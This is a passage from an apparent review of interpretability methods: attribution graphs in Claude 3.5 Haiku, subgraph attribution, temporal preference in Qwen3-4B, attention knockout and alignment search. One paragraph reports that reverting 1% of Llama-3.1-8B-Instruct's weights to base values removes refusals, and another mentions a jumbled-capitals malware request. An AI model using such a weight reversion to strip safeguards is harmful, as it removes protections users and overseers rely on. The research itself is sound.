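In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

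The graph contained both a two-step route and a direct one. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-promoting groups then both activated features that promote "Austin", and each group also raised the Austin logit directly. In the direct route, edges ran from the Dallas features straight to the Austin features.

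The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. They set the activations in a supernode to a negative multiple of their normal values and calculated how this changed the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then held those outputs fixed and ran the original model from the end of that range.

Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but barely affected the group that promotes capitals. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the capital-promoting and Austin groups but left the Texas group largely unchanged. Suppressing the capital-promoting group made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

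They also tried replacing the intermediate step with a group of "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, Haiku output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger activations.

The swap is better evidence than the drop in the Texas group. The experiments held attention weights fixed, so suppressing a source almost guarantees the change that its direct edge predicts. A stronger test is whether the effect continues through later features to the answer, and the swap produced the specific answer that the graph predicted.

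The evidence is somewhat weaker because the interventions were so strong. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero to change the output, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These experiments show that the groups of features can control the answer, but not how much each route normally contributes.

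### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens instead of errors. Completeness is the share of node inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates another, which promotes the answer. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of the three steps, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

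In one example from the 18-layer model, two graphs of the same prompt had the scores below. Both used transcoders with 10 million features and the default pruning.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt's tokens. Switching to cross-layer transcoders also brought the biggest improvement across a larger set of prompts. The higher replacement score may come partly from shorter paths, since errors can enter at every step. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. But these shorter paths may also depart from the model's own structure, as in the Copenhagen example, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean the graph is more accurate.

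The scores also depend on how much researchers prune. On one acronym prompt, the default settings produced a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a graph with 236 nodes reached 0.87.

Sometimes the errors hide what researchers want to know. Haiku refused a request, written in jumbled capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

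A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which the names of famous people suppress. To find these features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

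Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method, and the cases they published come from the successes. In roughly half of the rhyming poems they studied, they found features for a planned rhyme that were active before the line began. In the others, the Haiku model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

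### Predicting what an intervention will do

An accurate graph should predict what happens in the original model when any feature changes. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which features affect which others, although fixed attention makes some of the agreement automatic.

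A broader test applied the same changes to the original and local replacement models and compared all the resulting activations. One layer later, the activations had changed in similar directions in the two models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, more in the size of the changes than in their direction. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones, unless an experiment has confirmed the effect at the end of the chain. Attention was again fixed in both models, so the test couldn't reveal errors from changes in attention.

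*DifFRACT* (2026) runs a similar test on an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. It builds attribution graphs using one transcoder per layer and compares them with the effects of removing single features from the original model. It reports agreement comparable to the 2025 language-model work, though the two tests weren't identical. The result suggests that the approach isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but it adds little evidence about language models.

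### Open tools and replications

Anthropic released a library for building these graphs in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship programme, and Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can create and share graphs. The library computes a graph, displays it so the user can group and label its nodes, and lets the user change features to test a hypothesis.

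PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for several families of open models, including versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters. It also lists transcoders for each layer of Qwen3-4B. Researchers could already use these to divide the MLP nodes in the temporal preference study into features, but not its attention heads. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs.

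In a joint 2025 report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind describe how several groups reproduced the method. In Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, they again found a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside shortcuts. In Llama-3.2-1B, Hanna and Mueller found features that track where a clause ends. Changing these features altered how the model continued ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file".

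Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder to study the Greater-Than task in GPT-2. The graph contained many partial rules, including a feature that activated only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Earlier researchers, who used heads and MLP layers, described the circuit differently. The transcoder's training favours features that are rarely active, which may partly explain why the rules are so narrow.

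The groups also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2 and found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even with the same number of parameters. In another experiment, they trained a set of transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions match GPT-2's more closely. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore match the original model's output more closely without giving a more complete graph.

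Addition shows another limit. Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. "Lookup table" features lie between the inputs and the sum, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain that some such step is necessary because a feature that adds its inputs and applies a threshold can't directly detect only the pairs that sum to 5. If it activates for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also activate for 1+3 or 2+4, because the pre-activations for the first two pairs have the same total as those for the other two.

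Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs don't seem to recover this structure and that transcoders can "shatter" it into separate features. Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict, because their features for approximate size and last digit resemble parts of the same method. But a graph for one sum doesn't show the general rule, which researchers would have to work out from many sums.

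### Labelling features automatically

Reading an attribution graph by hand can take an experienced researcher about two hours. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) automates the labelling and grouping of features. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes a few similar prompts that vary them. The method then records where each feature activates most strongly and uses fixed rules to assign it a role and a name.

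On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature in Gemma-2-2B peaked on "is". In the new prompts, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always before "capital", so the method labelled it as a feature that promotes "capital" rather than one that detects "is". The method then grouped features with the same role and name into a supernode.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed features for one entity and amplified the matching features for another. They counted a swap as successful if the model gave the answer for the second entity. They let attention change normally, which avoids some of the agreement that results from holding attention fixed. For comparison, they ran the same tests with equal numbers of random features from the same layers.

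| Question | Swaps tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The success rates count the best result from up to seven combinations of groups, and other strengths were tried when the default failed. They therefore overstate how often a single planned intervention would work. The rates for random features count the best of three random sets, with the same kind of search for a strength. The number of tries differed, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for capitals and books.

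In 49 swaps meant to change another state's answer to Austin, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human-made groups 38 times. Features chosen for having the most influence in the graph, without the labels, succeeded at most six times. The comparison with human labels is limited because people had labelled only the Dallas graph, and both methods used automatic groups for the other states.

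These results support the labels more than the edges. A swap can succeed because the "Texas" features represent Texas, even if the graph is wrong about which features activate them or how their effect reaches the answer.

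## What is gained and lost between the two levels of detail

In their usual forms, subgraph attribution and feature tracing compare as follows.

| | Subgraph attribution | Feature tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which parts of the model does this task depend on? | Which steps led from this prompt to this answer? |
| Scope | An average over many prompt pairs | One prompt |
| Fidelity | The original model, with some activations replaced | A rebuilt model, with fixed attention and error nodes |
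| Cost | Usually seconds to hours of computing per task | Hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours to train transcoders once, then up to two hours of reading per graph |
| What a person can read off | Where the model does the work, but not what each part does | Named steps, with gaps where errors or attention carry the information |

Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". Subgraph attribution might show that prompts like this depend on a particular MLP layer, but that layer may hold features for Dallas, Texas and many unrelated things, so the result wouldn't show whether the model works out the state first. The attribution graph does show a "Texas" step, but a researcher would need more graphs to claim that the model usually takes it.

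Subgraph attribution has an advantage in fidelity because it doesn't need to reconstruct anything. If a subgraph is wrong, the cause is the scoring, the selection or the choice of corrupted prompts. A feature graph can go wrong in these ways too, and its features may also misdescribe the MLP layers. But a faithful subgraph can still explain very little, as when the subgraph is the whole model, which is perfectly faithful to itself.

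The two methods also differ in how much work they need up front. Transcoders take a lot of work to train, but a group can train them once and use them on every prompt it later studies in that model. Subgraph attribution doesn't need this training, which suits a small team studying one behaviour in a new model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* ran all but one of its experiments on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, and says the whole project takes less than two weeks to reproduce.

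### Unit size and scope are separate choices

The table above varies both the size of the units and the number of prompts. All four combinations exist, although people often treat size and number as a single choice.

| | Many prompts | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, MLP layers and their edges | The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | The query circuits of Wu and Barez |
| Neurons or features | The 200-neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B | The graph for the Dallas prompt |

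Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers. They list the objects researchers can study, from token vectors to single features, separately from the methods for finding the important ones.

Separating the choice of unit size from the choice of prompts helps explain why results differ. If a head-level circuit for a task looks simple and a feature graph of one prompt looks complicated, the cause may be the smaller units or an unusual prompt. To find out which, a researcher has to change one choice and hold the other fixed.

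Small units make a wide scope harder to achieve. A head exists on every prompt, but a feature may be active on one prompt and inactive on a very similar one, as with the twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Small units are also often specific to one token position, so averaging over prompts requires the positions to match. The temporal preference researchers made all 320 prompts in one dataset exactly 34 tokens long. In another dataset, where lengths varied, they matched section headings such as "CONSTRAINT" and interpolated between them.

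### One method on five sets of units

Arora and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of unit sizes. They trained Matryoshka Attribution on five bases, changing the units while keeping the method and the aim the same.

| Basis | One unit | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | A head, an MLP layer or the input | Four, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B |
| Edges | A connection between two nodes | The same four |
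| MLP neurons | One neuron at one token | Llama-3.1-8B only |
| MLP neurons and heads | One neuron or one head at one token | Llama-3.1-8B only |
| Sparse autoencoder features | One feature of an MLP layer's output at one token | Llama-3.1-8B only |

On the public test set, the method did significantly better than every baseline that Arora and colleagues tuned, for both nodes and edges. They added four subject–verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks for the three finer bases. They report strong results at every level of detail on both CPR, which gives most weight to large subgraphs, and compactness, which gives more weight to small ones.

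These results show that one training procedure can rank both large and small units, but we can't use them to judge which size gives the better explanation, because scores aren't comparable across bases. Subgraph size is measured as a percentage of the units in the basis, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,057 nodes but about 459,000 neurons per token. The smallest size on the benchmark, 0.1%, is therefore a single node, or about 9,200 neurons on a 20-token prompt.

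The bases also leave different parts of the model running. When the units are MLP neurons, the attention heads can't be removed, so even a tiny subgraph can use every head. Adding heads to the basis removes this advantage. With sparse autoencoder features, heads again run normally, but Arora and colleagues score the reconstruction error as a separate unit. A high rank for the error would show that the subgraph depends on something the features don't describe.

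Small units are also harder to rank. With its usual settings, the optimiser Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a unit with a gradient of 0.0001 moves about as far in one step as a unit with a gradient of 1. This matters little for a thousand nodes, but among millions of neurons, nearly all of them irrelevant, it lets noise change the scores. Arora and colleagues therefore added 0.01 to the divisor for the finer bases, so that the unit with the smaller gradient moves only about 1% as far as the other.

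Researchers also studied individual weights, which are smaller units than neurons. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, with the base model from which Meta trained it, and looked for the weight changes that make the chat model refuse requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base-model values was enough to remove refusals while maintaining the model's other capabilities. The units here are very small, but their scope is very wide. Because 1% of eight billion weights is 80 million, far too many for a person to interpret, researchers can locate the change well enough to reverse it but can't explain from this result how refusal works.

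At the node level, attribution methods disagreed mostly about the MLP layers. A whole MLP layer may be a particularly poor unit of analysis because it combines thousands of neurons with little in common.

### Five attempts to locate temporal preference

The June 2026 study of temporal preference shows how much a careful coarse analysis can reveal. A typical prompt presents a choice between "20,000 dollars in 6 months" and "500,000 dollars in 10 years" and may set a deadline, such as eight months. Other prompts contain questions such as whether innovation should aim for products a company can ship this quarter or technologies that matter in 20 years.

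The model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. It answers without first writing out its reasoning, which keeps the token positions fixed and makes patching easier. The researchers looked for the relevant parts in five ways. One was to train probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the model's activations whether a text describes a short-term or a long-term choice.

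| Approach | Prompts | Units | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 300 pairs of choices without time words | The residual stream at each layer | Layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy |
| EAP-IG | Short questions with two options | Heads and MLP neurons | Attention at layers 22 and 24, MLP neurons at layers 31 to 35 |
| EAP-IG | Investment choices | Whole attention and MLP outputs, and the residual stream | Attention at layers 20 to 24, MLP layer 31 |
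| Activation patching | 71 pairs of investment choices | The same | Attention at layers 24 and 21, MLP layers 35 and 31 |
| Activation patching | 160 pairs of goals to classify as short-term or long-term | The same | Attention at layers 24, 26 and 30, MLP layers 18 and 8 to 11 |

The last approach tests a related skill rather than a preference. The model has to say which kind of goal a prompt describes. One prompt describes cooking a warm dinner for the family, and its partner describes becoming a top chef in the city.

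The researchers conclude that the first four approaches converge on layers 17 to 35. That is weak evidence of localization, because the range covers 19 of the model's 36 layers. The agreement on attention at layer 24 is more informative, because all four approaches that score attention put that layer at or near the top, using different prompts and methods. In the patching experiment on investment choices, corrupting the attention output at layer 24 scored about 0.56, while the next three components scored about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24.

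The four aren't fully independent, though, because two of them used the same investment prompts. A more serious problem is that layer 24 may do something more general, such as moving to the last token whatever information decides the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the preference and classification tasks may share only a "common decision readout". They also found that probes on layers 19 to 31 could detect whether a chain of arithmetic contained errors, with roughly 95% accuracy, so the region isn't specific to time. A good control would be to patch choices in the same format that have nothing to do with time. If attention at layer 24 still came first, its role would probably be to deliver answers.

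The approaches' results differ most for the MLP layers. The three approaches that scored MLPs on preferences picked out layers 31 to 35, while the classification experiment picked out much earlier ones. The different task could explain this, but the difference also fits the broader pattern of disagreement that Arora and colleagues found.

The patching scores also suggest how the components work together. For the most important attention layers, noising had a much larger effect than denoising. The paper interprets this as redundant encoding. In the toy gates, however, a larger noising effect indicates an AND gate, not redundancy, so the attention layers may be steps in one process rather than spare copies of each other.

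### Reading at layer 26, steering at layers 19 to 22

The probes were most accurate at layer 26, but that wasn't the best place to change the model's preference. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of the direction learned by the layer-26 probe to the residual stream at one layer. They then measured the preference as the average log-probability of the long-term option minus that of the short-term one.

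| Layer where they added the direction | Score at strength 20 |
|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 |
| 21 | 0.72 |
| 22 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.46 |
| 26 | 0.40 |
| 27 | 0.35 |

Without steering, the score was 0.17. Steering at either layer 21 or layer 22 with strength 50 raised it to 1.39, which multiplies the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4. On open-ended questions, steering at layers 19 to 22 also shifted the answers in both directions, according to another language model's ratings. The researchers didn't check those ratings against human ratings. Steering at layer 26 had little effect.

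A probe shows what can be read from an activation, but not whether the model uses it. A direction may be easiest to read after the model's output is determined, when changing the direction no longer affects the output.

But the exact layers deserve less weight. The probe's test set had 120 activations, so the 99.2% accuracy at layer 26 means one mistake. Any other layer above 95% made at most five, and the probes passed that level at around layer 17, so layer 26 is only the best of many nearly equal layers. The steering sweep began at layer 19, which was already tied for the best score at strength 20, so earlier layers might work just as well. The sweep also used the layer-26 direction and the same strengths at every layer. Activations usually grow larger in later layers, so the same addition is a smaller relative change there. To separate the effect of the layer from the effects of direction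 and relative strength, the researchers could learn a direction at each layer, scale it to the size of that layer's activations, and start the sweep earlier.

### From thinly spread scores to a distributed mechanism

When the researchers applied EAP-IG to the short questions, no head or neuron stood out. The scores fell off gradually, with no natural cutoff. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives inconsistent figures for the top component's share of the total score, below about 1% in one passage and below 0.1% in others. The scores are very diffuse on either figure.

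One possible conclusion is that the mechanism itself involves a very large number of parts. The researchers call this likely in one appendix, but in another they leave open whether the spread is real or comes from the method. The argument for a distributed mechanism needs three premises:

1. The scores are accurate, so a unit with a low score really has a small effect.
2. The units match the parts of the mechanism, so the model doesn't spread one part over many units.
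3. The prompts all use one mechanism, so the average doesn't combine several.

The first premise is doubtful because EAP-IG only estimates the effect of patching. The researchers say the version they used compounds two approximations, and treat the result as a "selection prior", a way to narrow the search.

Small estimation errors can make a compact mechanism look diffuse when there are many units. Suppose 20 units each have an effect of 1 and 200,000 others have none, but the estimates for those others are off by 0.001 on average. The absolute values of these errors add up to 200, which brings the total to 220. The 20 important units then account for only about 9% of the total, or 0.45% each. Researchers could check for such errors by measuring exact effects for a random sample of heads and neurons, including some with low scores.

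Whether a circuit looks sparse depends on the units being scored. The researchers described the circuit as sparse because the patching experiment found four leading components, but those components were whole layers, while EAP-IG scored individual heads and neurons. A circuit can be concentrated in a few layers and still be spread across many neurons. For example, if a model has ten layers of 1,000 neurons and each neuron in layer 7 contributes 0.05% of the effect, layer 7 contributes half of the total even though none of its neurons looks important individually.

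The mechanism could also be simple in units that nobody scored. On these short questions, a probe found a single direction that separates the two kinds of choice almost perfectly. If hundreds of neurons each write a little to that direction, each neuron's score will be tiny, even though a single number in the residual stream captures their combined effect. To test this, researchers could score layers, heads, neurons and transcoder features on the same prompts and count how many of each they need to reach the same faithfulness. If a few dozen features could replace thousands of neurons, the mechanism would appear spread out mostly because neurons were chosen as the units.

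Some evidence counts against the third premise. The researchers split their investment pairs into 57 in which both prompts had a deadline and 10 in which neither did. They measured how much patching the MLP layers disturbed the model's output by the output's entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain of its next token. Entropy peaked at about 1.4 nats with deadlines and about 0.3 nats without them. Without deadlines, the effect of corrupting attention was limited to layers 21 and 22. The researchers infer that the MLP layers process the deadline instead of encoding the preference. Ten pairs are too few to be confident, but the model may well handle the two kinds of prompt differently.

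The model's behaviour also supports this. In another test, the researchers offered the model a smaller sum in six months or a larger one in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger one about half the time, depending almost entirely on which option came first. With no deadline, or one of ten years or more, it nearly always chose the larger sum, whatever the order. A dataset covering all these cases would mix prompts where the model responds to time with prompts where it responds to the order of the options.

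Averaging over several mechanisms also spreads the scores across more units. If ten groups of prompts each depend on a different set of ten units, each unit might have 10% of the score within its own group but only 1% in the average. To check, researchers could score each prompt separately and group the prompts by their scores, as Rai and colleagues did. If a few units dominate the scores for single prompts, the averaging caused the spread.

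The diffuse scores are therefore weak evidence for a distributed mechanism. Instead of relying on the shares, researchers could test this more directly by keeping the highest-scoring units, corrupting everything else, and counting how many units they need to preserve the choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement. If temporal preference needed tens of thousands, even with accurate scores and similar prompts, the case for a distributed mechanism would be much stronger.

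### How large a model each level can handle

Model size doesn't clearly separate the two levels. By October 2026, researchers had applied subgraph attribution to models with as many as 14 billion parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues had pruned edges in CodeLlama-13B, and the temporal preference researchers had patched whole layers in nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Researchers had also traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't disclosed, and open transcoders were available for a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Researchers may have applied both methods to larger models, since laboratories don't publish all their internal work.

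Coarse results may become less informative as models grow. In all nine Qwen3 models, attention had its largest effect about 60 to 70% of the way through the layers. But the best denoising score for a single attention layer fell from about 0.9 in the smallest models to between 0.18 and 0.30 in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that the circuit is more distributed in larger models. The comparison is uncertain because the smallest models barely distinguished the clean prompts from the corrupted ones, which makes their scores unstable. If the trend is real, the coarse method will still find the right region in a larger model, but no single layer will account for much of the behaviour.

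### Using the coarse result to narrow the search

It makes sense to start with the coarse level because it takes less work. The temporal preference researchers name finer circuit tracing as a next step, and their results suggest starting with the heads in layers 21 and 24 and the features in MLP layers 31 and 35. Someone who had to train transcoders would then need them for those two MLP layers instead of 36.

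Patching can also narrow the search by token position. In one pair of investment prompts, patching different positions across a 166-token prompt showed that noising had its main effect at positions 83 to 106, where the prompt states the deadline, and denoising at positions 130 to 140, where the model starts its answer. Together, these regions contain 35 tokens, about a fifth of the prompt. The attention outputs mattered almost only at the answer. This gives a specific hypothesis to test at the finer level, that heads near layer 24 read the deadline from the earlier tokens when the model is about to choose.

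Transcoders already exist for Qwen3-4B, so some of the work may already be done. However, the study used a later version of that model, and transcoders trained on one version may reconstruct the other less accurately. Researchers would first have to measure the errors. If the transcoders work, the coarse result would mainly save reading time, since a person could concentrate on the part of each graph it identified.

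The first step may discard something important. In the classification experiment, patching only the last token showed no effect for attention at layer 18 or for MLP layers 8 to 11. All of them ranked highly when the researchers patched every token at once, so a search narrowed using the last token alone would have missed them. The first filter should therefore be lenient, and researchers should test what it removed by corrupting all of those parts together. They can also check the finer graph. If much of the influence on the chosen features comes from layers outside the selected region, the region is too small.

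## What information an edge carries

An important edge shows that one node's output matters to another. It doesn't show which tokens the information moves between, what the information is, which directions of the activation hold it, or when the model uses it. Two accounts of a behaviour can have the same edges and differ on all of these points.

Take the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers in the IOI circuit. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they make the name movers attend less to the first "John". They could carry the name's identity ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). Either account explains the answer "Mary", and corrupting the edges with three unrelated names disrupts both signals. To separate the accounts, a researcher can copy what the edges carry on another prompt into this one:

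| Prompt that supplies the edges' contents | Answer if they carry identity | Answer if they carry position |
|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | John |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | Mary |

Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which they inverted each signal separately, point mainly to position.

### Blocking attention between tokens

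Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so blocking it is one way to find the route that information takes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called attention knockout. It sets the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer. The attention weight becomes zero, so no information moves from the earlier token to the later one in that layer.

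They tested a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J, which has six billion, on about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", both the subject and the relation matter for the answer "Apple". They blocked attention from the last token to earlier words over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other earlier words, which state the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, regardless of which came first in the prompt.

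Geva and colleagues converted the activation at the subject's last token into scores over the vocabulary to see what information it held. In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They concluded that early MLP layers add facts about the subject at its last token, the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and later attention heads then extract the matching fact. They observed this last step in about 70% of predictions.

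Other models may recall facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token.

Knockout can also miss a route, because the subject's information can move to another token in an early layer and reach the end of the prompt from there. Blocking a token raises the attention weights on the others, so part of the damage may come from the head's added attention to them.

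### Routes from a single forward pass

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace connections between tokens without any intervention. Their graph has a node for each token after every attention and MLP block. Each node is a sum of incoming vectors, and they score each vector $z_j$ by how close it is to the sum $y$:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

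Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its share of the total proximity. If the incoming vectors are (3, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), their sum is (4, 1) and their proximities are 3, 3 and 0. The first two edges therefore each get half the importance, and the third gets none, even though its vector changed the sum. The method starts at the last token and works backwards, keeping every edge above a threshold.

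This takes one forward pass. For 50 IOI prompts it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. The routes in GPT-2 small contained most of the heads in the known circuit, plus several that were active on every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed those extra heads by subtracting the results for prompts with three unrelated names. This also removed the previous-token heads, which the model uses on both kinds of prompt.

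Ferrando and Voita made a similar comparison on Greater-Than. The heads that compare years stayed just as active when the contrasting prompt used "01" as the starting year, because the model still has to find a number above 01. They became less active when it used "00". Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching results depend too much on the choice of corrupted prompt.

But the routes only show which vectors are large in a sum, and the answer may not depend on those vectors. This may explain why the method's subgraphs for IOI in Qwen were barely more faithful than random ones on the MIB benchmark.

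### Keeping token positions apart

Most automatic methods measure effects on the answer, but they add up each edge's scores over all tokens. An edge with a score of 100 at one token and −98 at another gets a total of 2. An edge with small effects at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores from cancelling across tokens changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9%. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any token, instead of their total effect, changed 17.5%.

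The method therefore scores each edge separately at each token and adds edges that cross between tokens. To score a crossing edge, it corrupts one value, key or query, recomputes the head's output exactly, and uses attribution patching to estimate the effect of the change. A high score for a value means the information the head copies from that token matters. A high score for a key or query means the information affects which tokens the head attends to.

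To match positions across prompts, the paper divides each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span of a Greater-Than sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the spans and assigned tokens to them. On its own, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits were less faithful. When the researchers also marked the tokens that most affected the model's output, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as a person had done. The first two digits are the same for every possible answer, and the last two set the minimum.

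On IOI, Greater-Than and a test of gender bias, circuits that distinguish positions reproduced the model's next token with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. Part of the difference comes from how the paper counts edges, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every token. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, which rules out datasets with more varied sentences.

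### Swapping one variable

A crossing edge shows where information comes from, but the information could still be a name, a position or something else. To test a hypothesis about what it is, researchers write a simple algorithm whose steps compute named variables. They run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds one variable from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

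The part to copy need not be a set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". The network rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. P is false and Q is true in the base run, and both are true in the source run, so copying P from the source should change the base run's answer to "true".

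| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base, with $h_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base, with P swapped after undoing the rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping the first neuron fails because each neuron holds a mixture of P and Q. Undoing the rotation separates them.

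In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so Geiger and colleagues learn it. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), replaces the base activation with

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(S\,R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - S)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $S$ selects the first few rotated coordinates. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis, in which a leftover subspace can hold activity that doesn't matter for the behaviour. The original method needs a manual search for the number of coordinates to swap, while a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

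Even perfect accuracy may not identify the variable. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But this subspace could be divided into two parts, one for each word's identity. Swapping both identities also swaps the relation between them, so the first test would give the same result whether the subspace held the relation or the two identities. In a network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, the variable for whether a pair matched didn't divide this way.

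The same kind of test could settle whether attention at layer 24 in Qwen3-4B carries the deadline or the result of comparing the deadline with the two delays. Suppose the base prompt offers money in six months or ten years, with a deadline of eight months, and the model chooses the earlier payment. The source prompt has the same deadline, but the later payment arrives after seven months, and the model chooses it. Copying the edge's contents from the source prompt into the base prompt should leave the choice unchanged if the edge carries the deadline, but switch it to the ten-year option if the edge carries the result of the comparison. The test would need prompts on which the model responds to the deadline, since on many it seemed to follow the order of the options instead.

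### How well researchers can find known variables

MIB's second track tests methods for finding variables chosen in advance. In the multiple-choice task, for example, one variable is the correct answer's position in the list and another is the answer token, such as "D". If the options are always labeled A to D, the fourth option is always "D", so only prompts with other labels can distinguish the two variables. The distinction resembles the one between position and identity in IOI.

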